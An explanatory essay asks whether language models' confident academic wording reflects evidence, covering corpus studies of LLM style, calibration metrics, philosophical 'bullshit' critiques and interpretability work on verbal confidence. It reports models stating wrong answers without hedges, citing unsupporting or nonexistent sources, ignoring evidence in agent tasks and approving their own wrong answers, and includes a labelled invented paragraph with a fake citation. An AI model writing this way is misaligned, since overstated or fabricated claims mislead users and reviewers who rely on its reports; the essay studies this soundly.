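# Does the confident scholarly style of language models reflect evidence, or only imitate it?

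## Scholarly style, evidential support and how the match between them is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models, and researchers use them to answer questions and to draft and polish papers. On factual subjects, the models tend to write in a scholarly style, meaning one with the surface features of academic prose: assertive summaries that combine findings, technical vocabulary, citations, named frameworks, and hedges, which are words such as "may" or "suggests" that weaken a claim.

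In careful human writing, these features carry information about evidential support, meaning how far the available data, sources or proof justify the strength with which an author states a claim. A chemist who writes "demonstrates" must defend a stronger claim than one who writes "suggests", and a citation lets the reader check the source. Researchers disagree about whether the features are also informative when a language model produces them. Some regard the style as imitation learned from millions of papers. Others point to experiments in which models give usable estimates of whether their answers are correct, which their wording could in principle convey. Still others attribute unsupported confidence to the later stages of training, which may reward confident prose regardless of the evidence for it.

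### A made-up example

The paragraph below is an invented example of what a language model might write for a user who has supplied attendance figures from twelve schools that moved their first lesson later. The schools, the citation and the framework do not exist.

> Later school start times substantially improve attendance. Analysis of the twelve participating schools demonstrates a robust association between start time and daily attendance, consistent with prior work on circadian misalignment (Harlow and Petrescu, 2019). These findings suggest that absenteeism may be best understood through a Chronobiological Alignment Framework, in which institutional schedules, sleep architecture and motivational readiness jointly shape engagement.

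The assertive verbs come early, with "improve" stating a cause and "demonstrates" presenting the matter as settled. "Substantially" and "robust" are boosters, the opposite of hedges. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) takes this distinction from the linguist Ken Hyland and gives "proven" as a typical booster and "might" as a typical hedge. The technical terms ("circadian misalignment", "sleep architecture") make the writer sound like a member of the field. The citation appears to offer a way to check the claim, and the capital letters make a loose idea about tired teenagers look like an established theory.

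The position of the hedges also matters. "Suggest" and "may" appear only in the last sentence, where they soften a framework that attendance figures couldn't test. The causal claim at the start, which the figures are relevant to, has no hedge.

### What corpus studies find

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to journal articles. They asked each model for 500 more words in the same style and compared the result with the human author's own continuation. Chatbot-type models used present participial clauses ("drawing on recent evidence, ...") at two to five times the human rate and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) at one and a half to two times. Rewriting by models changes text in the same direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*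 (2026), three models that revised human drafts raised the use of adjectives by 57 to 90% and cut pronouns by 40 to 60%.

Prose of this kind has spread into the research literature. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues) estimates from shifts in word frequency that by September 2024 models had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, against 7.7% in mathematics. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compares 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and finds that formal words such as "utilize" gained on plain ones such as "use". In the paper's pilot study, twenty experts rated model-improved passages as more understandable and more exciting than the human originals.

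Findings conflict on hedging, the feature closest to evidential support. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, studied 44,946 machine-learning papers and found that hedges in abstracts fell by 22.8% after ChatGPT's release, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive verbs such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. The phrase "novel framework that" became 8.2 times as common. They interpret the loss of hedges as a sign that machine assistance removes caution. But Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, followed 638,937 preprint records and found that the trend in hedging shifted downward in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology and upward in medicine. They conclude that there was no universal move toward assertiveness and make no claim about what caused the changes. Longer words were a more consistent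 finding, appearing in all four fields. Both studies compare periods, so neither can be used to identify which sentences a model wrote.

Counting hedges also doesn't show whether they mean anything. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to separate genuine hedges, which tie a claim to an identifiable basis, from "performed" ones, which only sound uncertain. In 225 argumentative essays, performed hedges appeared about 0.11 times per sentence in machine-written text and 0.06 times in human text, whether or not the writer was an expert. Machine-written essays also had nearly twice as many triads (runs of three parallel items, like the one that closes the invented paragraph) as essays by experts. The models used more genuine hedges than the human non-experts did, perhaps because the prompt asked for honest engagement with uncertainty. A language model did the labelling, without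 a full check against human coders, so the distinction between genuine and performed hedges is less reliable than the figures make it look.

Something similar may explain why the phrase "rather than" has become more common. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found it seven times as often in language technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. Some uses decline to make a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". None of the 2019 uses they coded did this, but about a tenth of those in Claude's first drafts did, and more than a fifth of those in drafts Claude had revised after a critical review. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that naming a cruder claim and declining to make it is an easy way to display calibration.

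### How a model comes to write this way

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, including papers and textbooks, and adjust it whenever it gives too little probability to the word that actually came next. A model that predicts well has learned that "our results" often precedes "demonstrate" and that a name and a year in brackets tend to follow a statement about earlier work. It has also learned many facts, since facts help with prediction. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions.

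Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the base model on examples of requests and good responses until it behaves as an assistant. They then train it from human feedback. People, or models used in their place, compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers can use these choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores responses, and adjust the assistant toward high scores. Alternatively, they can adjust the assistant directly on the choices.

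Much of the distinctive style seems to enter after the prediction stage. Reinhart and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 and found that the base versions used most grammatical features at close to human rates. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly reports that a base model matched human style best overall. It is harder to establish which of the later steps is responsible, because companies seldom document them.

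Raters' preferences are an obvious possible explanation for the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that in two datasets of human choices, responses containing "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of being chosen than responses without it, after controlling for length. Confident wording can also affect machine reviewers' scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that adding hedges to confidently worded versions of 504 papers lowered the scores that three different models gave them, though adding boosters did not reliably raise scores. However, Zamaraeva and colleagues also found that "rather than" was no more common after preference training than before it in Tülu 3, an open model with a published version from each stage of training. The habit may depend on the particular data that commercial developers use.

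Raters can also reward accuracy, and some preference datasets list honesty and truthfulness among their criteria. Training therefore connects the wording to the evidence indirectly, and this connection is only as good as the raters' ability to notice when a sentence claims too much.

### Four things the style might track

Confident wording can "reflect the evidence" in four senses, and a text can do so in one sense but not in another.

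A model's wording might track the truth of its claims, so that its flat statements are right more often than its hedged ones. A March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review illustrates a mismatch. Its staff gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

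A model's confident wording might match its internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. Researchers estimate internal confidence from the probabilities the model gives to its next words, from its internal activations, or from how often it repeats an answer when asked again. Suppose a model has learned the popular error that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If it gives that answer 19 times out of 20 and states it without a hedge, its wording matches its internal confidence even though the claim is false. This match is called faithful calibration. A lucky guess stated without a hedge would be true but not faithfully calibrated, because the model's internal confidence was low.

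Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether its cited source supports it. A model might correctly write that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain but cite a real paper about soil chemistry, which does not support the claim. It might also accurately report a 1970s textbook's explanation of how stress causes stomach ulcers. In that case the source supports the sentence, but later research has overturned the explanation.

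Finally, wording might match the data supplied for the task. If attendance in the twelve schools of the invented example had fallen, "Later school start times substantially improve attendance" would misreport the user's figures, even if it were true of schools in general and supported by a real study. A model can produce that sentence from memory without using the table. Researchers can check for this by changing the table and seeing whether the conclusion changes too, which is the idea behind tests of evidence grounding.

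A finer version of that test checks whether a model's belief moves by the right amount. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures each change in belief in decibels, a scale on which an increase of ten multiplies the odds by ten. When new evidence raises a model's belief by ten decibels, the odds that hypotheses of that kind turn out to be supported should be ten times what the starting belief implied. If the true change in the odds is smaller, the model has overreacted.

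### Calibration, expected calibration error and the Brier score

For the truth of claims, the standard yardstick is calibration: agreement between confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. If a calibrated model attaches a confidence of 45% to each of a large set of answers, about 45 in every 100 are right. Ulmer and colleagues give the condition as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p}) = \hat{p}$$

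where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ the correct one and $\hat{p}$ the confidence.

Ordinary prose has only expressed confidence, which is how sure the text sounds, instead of a numerical $\hat{p}$. Scoring it requires converting words into numbers, and that conversion is imprecise. Studies that Ulmer and colleagues review found people using or understanding "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Any calibration figure for wording therefore depends on the conversion used.

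Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the mismatch into one number. The analyst sorts $N$ claims into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight according to the number of claims in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of claims in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins, a common choice.

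Suppose a model words ten claims so confidently that a reader would give each a 95% chance of being correct, but only seven are. All ten fall into the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the error is $|0.70 - 0.95| = 0.25$. Even with so few claims, chance is an unlikely explanation. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being correct, seven or fewer would be correct about one time in ninety.

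The Brier score works claim by claim. It squares the distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the average:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. In the example, the seven correct claims score $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ each and the three wrong ones $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ each, for an average of 0.2725. This is slightly worse than the 0.25 that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives as the score for answering 50% to everything.

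A low ECE does not guarantee a low Brier score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push ECE toward zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence for every claim. A writer who put 70% on all ten claims would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing good claims from bad ones. That writer's Brier score would be 0.21, the lowest possible for anyone who gives all ten claims the same confidence. The assured writer's score is higher by 0.0625, which is the square of the 25-point gap. This follows a general rule, noted in *EpiCaR* (2026), that the Brier score splits into parts for calibration, resolution (how well the confidences separate right from wrong) and the uncertainty of the outcomes.

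The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates correct claims from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Suppose a third writer gives 97% confidence to each of the seven correct claims and 93% to each of the three wrong ones.

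| Confidence in the ten claims | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 97% on the seven correct, 93% on the three wrong | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 |

The third writer ranks the claims perfectly but is badly calibrated, having put 93% confidence on three false claims. Ranking, which AUROC measures, depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising them all while keeping that order leaves AUROC unchanged but can make calibration much worse. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) treats ranking and calibration as complementary properties because a signal can have either without the other.

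Poor calibration with good ranking is also the easier fault to repair. A reader who has checked a batch of the third writer's claims can learn to treat 97% as "safe" and 93% as "doubtful". But if a model writes "demonstrates" whether its confidence is 97% or 93%, the reader cannot learn to tell the two apart from the wording.

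## The view that the style is imitation

Some philosophers and scientists would not expect a language model's wording to show which of its claims are good. In their view, a model writes "demonstrates" because scholars often use the word in similar passages, and nothing in the model corresponds to the work that justifies a scholar in using it. The best-known version of this view takes its central idea from an essay about human talk.

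### Bullshit as indifference to truth

In "On Bullshit" (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that a liar tries to lead the listener away from what he believes is true, while a bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't mind whether what he says is true. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt says the bullshitter hides that "the truth-values of his statements are of no central interest to him". Bullshit can therefore be true. For example, a student who hasn't read the set book may fill an essay with sentences that sound informed, and some of them will be right.

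In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this concept to ChatGPT. They count an utterance as bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true, and they distinguish two kinds. In hard bullshit, the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what they are doing, as when the student pretends to have done the reading. Soft bullshit requires no such intention. Humphries describes it in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* as "simply an utterance produced without regard for the truth".

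Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which is speech or text produced without concern for truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they presumably come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they write that ChatGPT and its peers "cannot care" whether what they say is true. They are less sure that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead. Training arguably selected it for seeming like a person with beliefs, and one could treat that function as an intention to mislead, but they acknowledge that this step depends on disputed views about minds.

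Hicks and his co-authors accept that true sentences will often be more likely than false ones, since people write more accurately than chance. A human bullshitter can also be right much of the time. They object to "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot's confident errors, because it suggests that a process that normally perceives the world has failed. In their view, a model produces true and false sentences in the same way.

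Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, used statistical analysis to look for signs of indifference to truth in ChatGPT's writing. Such analysis can identify a manner of writing, but it can't establish indifference, because a careful author might write the same way.

### Text generation as a walk, and Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar verdict from the mechanics of generation. They picture a model's vocabulary as a network of points joined by arrows, where each arrow has a probability. At each step the model draws the next word from probabilities that depend on the words so far:

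$$w_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

Here $w_1, \ldots, w_t$ are the words so far and $w_{t+1}$ is the next one. An answer, including any apparent conclusion, is just the path that this random walk happens to take. After "Later school start times", the likely continuations might include "improve", "reduce" and "may", and the model draws one of them without separately consulting attendance records. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that the procedure treats true and false continuations alike.

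They then divide human judgment into seven stages and describe a "fault line" between people and models at each.

| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Interpret a whole situation | Cut text into fragments |
| Experience | Use memories, intuitive physics and learned concepts | Use statistical associations |
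| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with causal models | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have something at stake in a judgment | Predict words with nothing at stake |

Metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge, matters most for confident wording. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that models lack it entirely, and that when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words don't come from any internal confidence signal. This is a factual claim about what happens inside models, and researchers have looked for such signals.

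They use "Epistemia" for the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". A user receives a finished answer and feels informed, although nobody has weighed the evidence. They add that Epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and calibrated. If so, it is a problem with how people come to accept answers, and its existence would not show whether a model's confident sentences are right more often than its hedged ones. The claim about metacognition is directly relevant to that question.

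In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) make a related comparison between how models gather data and how scientists build knowledge. They emphasise tacit knowledge, which specialists use without writing it down, and they attribute the intelligence to the people.

### Equal eloquence on both sides

Colangelo and Galli (2026), in *The sophist in the server*, describe asking a model about a biological puzzle that had held them up for some time. It gave a polished account of the mechanism. When they asked for the opposite argument, it gave one "with equal confidence and coherence". They compare the model to the sophists, the teachers of rhetoric whom Plato portrayed as able to attack or defend any thesis. Labourdette (2026), in *The Tilting Mirror*, had a similar experience with six models, which produced equally assured arguments that an AI had written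 a particular op-ed and that it hadn't. These are anecdotes, but readers can easily try the same thing themselves.

Bayes' rule gives the consequence for a reader. Let $H$ be a hypothesis and $E$ the fact that the model has written an eloquent defence of it:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If the model would produce an equally good defence of $H$ whether or not $H$ were true, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The eloquence by itself is then no evidence for $H$, although the defence may mention facts that the reader can check. *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on work by the philosopher Ari Deller, discusses what happens when such arguments become common. Deller worries that they contaminate the stock of persuasive arguments from which people form beliefs,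 until persuasiveness no longer indicates good reasons.

This result covers only arguments for a position the user assigned. A barrister can argue either side on request and still have a fairly accurate private opinion about who is guilty. If a user asks an open question, the model has to choose a side, and its choice could help indicate which side is right even if its prose doesn't. Colangelo and Galli don't report asking their model which of the two mechanisms the evidence favoured.

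### The shared argument

These writers differ in emphasis, but their case against the scholarly style has a common core:

1. Training teaches a model which words tend to follow which in human text.
2. A system that has learned only this has no internal state that depends on whether a claim is true.
3. A writer with no such state is indifferent to truth, even when its sentences are correct.
4. Tools, retrieval and further training change which words are likely, without supplying the missing state.
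5. The model's confident style is therefore copied from writers who had evidence, and tells the reader nothing about the evidence for its own claims.

Not everyone who holds this view accepts every step of the argument. Colangelo and Galli grant that current models reason "in that limited but important sense," which includes self-critique and checking against sources. Hicks and his co-authors can conclude that models are indifferent to truth without the second step, from the models' lack of intentions alone.

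### Does learning from text rule out tracking the truth?

The most exact defence of the second step comes from Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, whose company builds a competing kind of model. They treat a written description as a lossy copy of the underlying data. A model that sees only the description can't recover what the description left out. If a question has $m$ possible answers, and $\eta$ bits of uncertainty about the answer remain after reading the description, then any model's chance of error satisfies

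$$P(\text{error}) \geq \frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m - 1)}$$

Suppose a report says only that attendance rose across twelve schools, and someone asks which school improved most. If all twelve are equally likely, $\eta = \log_2 12 \approx 3.58$, and the bound is $2.58/3.46$, or about 75%. No increase in the model's size can bring the error rate below that. (The bound is loose, since a guess would be wrong 92% of the time.)

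The theorem is sound, but it applies only to answers that the text doesn't contain. Text often contains the answer, or enough scattered clues to work it out. A detective who never visits the scene can still identify an unreliable witness by comparing forty statements. Vandeventer and colleagues also concede that a user can give the model the data directly, but they argue that the model will still interpret the data with habits it learned from prose.

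The random-walk metaphor doesn't establish the second step either. Each word is drawn without regard to truth, but the probabilities may still reflect what is true. They come from a large network that processes the whole preceding text, and the formula places no limit on what that network may represent. The same formula could even describe a person dictating a letter, since each word has some probability given the earlier ones. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) likewise calls the metaphor "insufficiently discriminating", because a model's probabilities depend on representations built up through many layers and not on fixed links between words.

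Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *This is BBS!*, describe a similar inference in linguistics, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman". It holds that models can't be linguistically competent because they are statistical systems that learn from strings, like the much simpler Markov models that preceded them. Their reply concerns grammar, so it doesn't show that models track truth. But it does show that we can infer little about a model's abilities from its training material alone. We need experiments to find out whether a model has a state that depends on truth.

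### Does indifference need an agent?

Hicks and his co-authors consider the objection that a rock is also indifferent to truth, yet nobody calls it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful text and appears to make assertions. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, however, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that chatbots don't bullshit, hallucinate or confabulate, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for their mistakes.

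In 2025 David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan replied to Hicks and his co-authors in the same journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*. Wyatt's *Output first* gives their three reasons for judging the text instead of the process behind it. First, developers tune some models for correctness, and those models appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, comparing models to human bullshitters treats them too much like people, since a careless human speaker could have cared about the truth, which is perhaps impossible for a model. Third, under the 2024 account everything a model writes is bullshit, including its good work. Wyatt contrasts a list of five articles that don't exist with a referee's report that finds real flaws in a draft. The 2024 account puts both in the same category, so it is of little use to a reader who wants to tell them apart.

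Wyatt doesn't consider these reasons decisive, but proposes a definition in the same spirit: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This definition applies well to scholarly style. In an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, a French menu offers "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and the waiter brings sardines in oil. An experienced diner could guess the dish from its name, but the name makes it sound far grander than it is. A "Chronobiological Alignment Framework" that amounts to "tired teenagers skip school" has the same fault.

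Another proposal defines bullshitting by a model's procedure rather than its attitude. A model bullshits if it answers a factual question without any step that checks whether the answer is true, so it can stop bullshitting without acquiring a mind. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying that it knew of no such incident. The second answer may have come from a new check, although nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that.

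The third step of the argument uses "indifferent" to mean both having no concern for truth and using wording that doesn't vary with the truth of one's claims. A model might be indifferent only in the first sense, just as a thermometer has no concern for the temperature but gives a reading that depends on it. Hicks and his co-authors make a good case that ChatGPT has no concern for truth. But the conclusion about scholarly style requires that its wording not vary with the truth of its claims, and they don't show this.

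### Tools, retrieval and rewards for correct answers

Hicks and his co-authors expected little from connecting a model to outside sources, because a model writes database queries as it writes everything else, by producing likely text. The query may therefore be wrong, or the model may misinterpret the reply. Their evidence came from 2023, when ChatGPT still made frequent errors when using the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard retrieval and tools as "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions", and warn that these additions can make answers more persuasive without making anyone responsible for them.

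More recent evidence supports some of this pessimism. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports a study in which researchers annotated 619 scientific reasoning tasks performed by agents (models that work in steps with tools). The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made claims without supporting evidence in 53%. They used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. Access to evidence clearly doesn't guarantee its use. But the agents did sometimes revise their output in response to evidence, so they are poor at using it rather than unable to.

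Cabitza and Colombo argue that the comparison behind Epistemia is unfair because it sets a person who has instruments, colleagues and institutions against a model without the systems that normally surround it. Part of the gap between them therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. They ask readers to imagine two doctors using the same model. One only asks it questions. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visually separate from the model's summary, displays conflicts between sources and requires the doctor to sign off each claim. The second doctor has much better grounds for relying on what the model writes, even though the model is no more of a thinker than in the first case.

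The point about the doctors is persuasive, and Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning in Epistemia while rejecting the explanation for it. However, in shifting to the whole practice, they don't address whether the model's wording shows which sentences need the most careful checking. The second doctor still faces that question, and it matters because nobody can check every sentence with equal care.

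The fourth step is harder to reconcile with training that rewards correct answers. When developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, they adjust it toward outputs that pass the check, however natural the failed ones sounded, so the training no longer aims only at likely text. In mathematics, a proof that passes a proof checker is valid whatever its author's attitude. But few claims about school attendance can be checked this way, and training on human ratings may even increase indifference to truth. The fourth step is therefore more plausible for ordinary scholarly prose than for mathematics.

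### Whether human scholars meet the standard

Doctoral students also learn to write "our results demonstrate" by reading papers in which other people wrote it. Everyone acquires an academic style by imitation, so we can't judge from the style's origin whether a particular use of it reflects evidence. Human authors also exaggerate. Colangelo and Galli note that researchers routinely use narrative, seniority and consensus to strengthen a claim or play down uncertainty. Cabitza and Colombo add that people mistake correlation for cause, express poorly calibrated confidence and fail to suspend judgment when they should. In Bakhshi's essays, the human non-experts used fewer genuine hedges than the models did.

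Much published research fails the standard that every confident sentence must result from an honest weighing of evidence. Science works despite this because other people can demand the data, repeat the experiment and criticise the author. A laboratory can apply the same checks to a model's draft, although the model has no reputation to lose and a human has to take responsibility for the result.

Until recently, writing fluently in the vocabulary of sleep research usually took years of training in the field, so fluency was some evidence of competence, though weak. A language model can write that way for anyone in seconds. Even if models exaggerated no more than people do, readers would have lost a clue they used to rely on.

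### What could show the view to be false

Experiments cannot refute two parts of the view. If soft bullshit requires only a lack of intentions, no measurement of accuracy can show that models don't produce it. Epistemia, by definition, persists even when a model is accurate and calibrated. The claim that models have no state that depends on truth is more open to testing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves call for tests of when systems express uncertainty or abstain, and of whether their conclusions change with the facts when familiar correlations no longer hold.

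One such test would use true claims and popular errors that appear equally often in the training text. If models have learned only what people tend to write, neither their wording nor any internal signal should separate the two groups, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. A score well above that would count against the second step of the argument.

A test of evidence grounding could use many invented tables of attendance before and after schools moved to a later start time. The tables would have the same schools, question and range of numbers, but attendance would rise after the change in half of them and fall in the other half. A model that only repeats what people usually write about school start times should report an improvement about equally often in both halves. The experimenter could also cut some tables from twelve schools to three. If the model reports the falls correctly and replaces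 "demonstrates" with "suggests" when the table shrinks, its wording depends on the data, and the view that the style is imitation is false for that model on that task.

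## The view that models have a usable sense of what they know

The argument that the style is only imitation assumes that a language model has no internal state that depends on whether its statements are true. Researchers who have looked inside models think they have found at least a rough version of such a state. In their view, a model estimates whether an answer is right, and this estimate can affect what it does and writes next. If so, a confident sentence could be informative even though the model learned its wording from other people's papers.

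The view requires only that a model's internal confidence be higher for right answers than for wrong ones and that the model be able to express this difference in words, whether or not it cares about truth.

### The 2022 experiments

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. It tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), nearly all of them base models. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to "A", "B" and so on were well calibrated. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

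The researchers then had the models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer again and asked it to choose "True" or "False". They took the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated, but with twenty worked examples it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

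Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models could predict, before trying a question, if they could answer it. They collected thirty answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict the share that would be correct. On new trivia questions, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The skill transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.62 for school mathematics problems. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

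The predictions also responded to evidence. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The figure rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although nobody had trained the model to take sources into account.

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis didn't distinguish the truth from what people say. A model that had learned which answers people usually give would also have done well on most of the study's questions.

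Language models and the methods for studying them have changed since 2022. People now mostly use assistants that have had further training. Many commercial products don't reveal token probabilities (the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words or word fragments), so users have to rely on what the model writes, such as "I'm 90% sure". Many current models also reason at length before answering. Researchers can now alter a model's internal activations to find out what produces a statement of confidence.

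### Where a stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model might have computed its confidence from the question and answer only when it reached the request, or it might already have stored an estimate at the line break. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request.

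The researchers altered activations at particular tokens and recorded how the stated confidence changed:

1. **Steering.** They averaged the activations for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and for 25 that it had rated "No chance", all of them correct, and took the difference. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. Doing the same one token later had no effect.
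2. **Restoring.** They replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 24% of the lost confidence in one of the model's middle layers. Restoring them one token later recovered none.
3. **Overwriting.** They left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average. This disrupted some of the confidence reports.
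4. **Swapping.** They moved line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no comparable effect, so the line break wasn't just storing the content of the answer.
5. **Blocking.** They prevented some tokens from drawing information from others. Cutting the end of the prompt off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the reports, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%.

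A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and steering at the line break worked best in earlier layers (21 to 25) than steering at the end of the prompt (30 to 35). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model computes its confidence automatically as it answers, stores it just after the answer, and retrieves it when someone asks. The experiments show only that the estimate exists after the answer is complete and before the request for it appears. The restoring experiment produced only a partial recovery, so information about confidence may also travel by other routes. In a reasoning model, Magistral Small, overwriting the line break had no effect, apparently because this information was spread through the written reasoning.

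The stored estimate contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the additional information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. Some of the additional information may therefore have little to do with correctness.

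### Whether models act on the signal

Internal confidence affects behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. The model declined 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly toward high confidence. This is direct evidence against the claim that models have no internal signal behind an expression of uncertainty. However, the signal wasn't very accurate. Activations just before the answer predicted whether it would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59.

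A model may also leave much of its doubt unexpressed. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma check its answers to 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of which it had answered correctly. It approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. These rates imply that more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong, so its rejections were informative. Its approvals were much less informative, since about 82% of approved answers were right, compared with 75.5% of all answers. Among the wrong answers, activations at the line break were far better than stated confidence and token probabilities at predicting which ones Gemma would reject.

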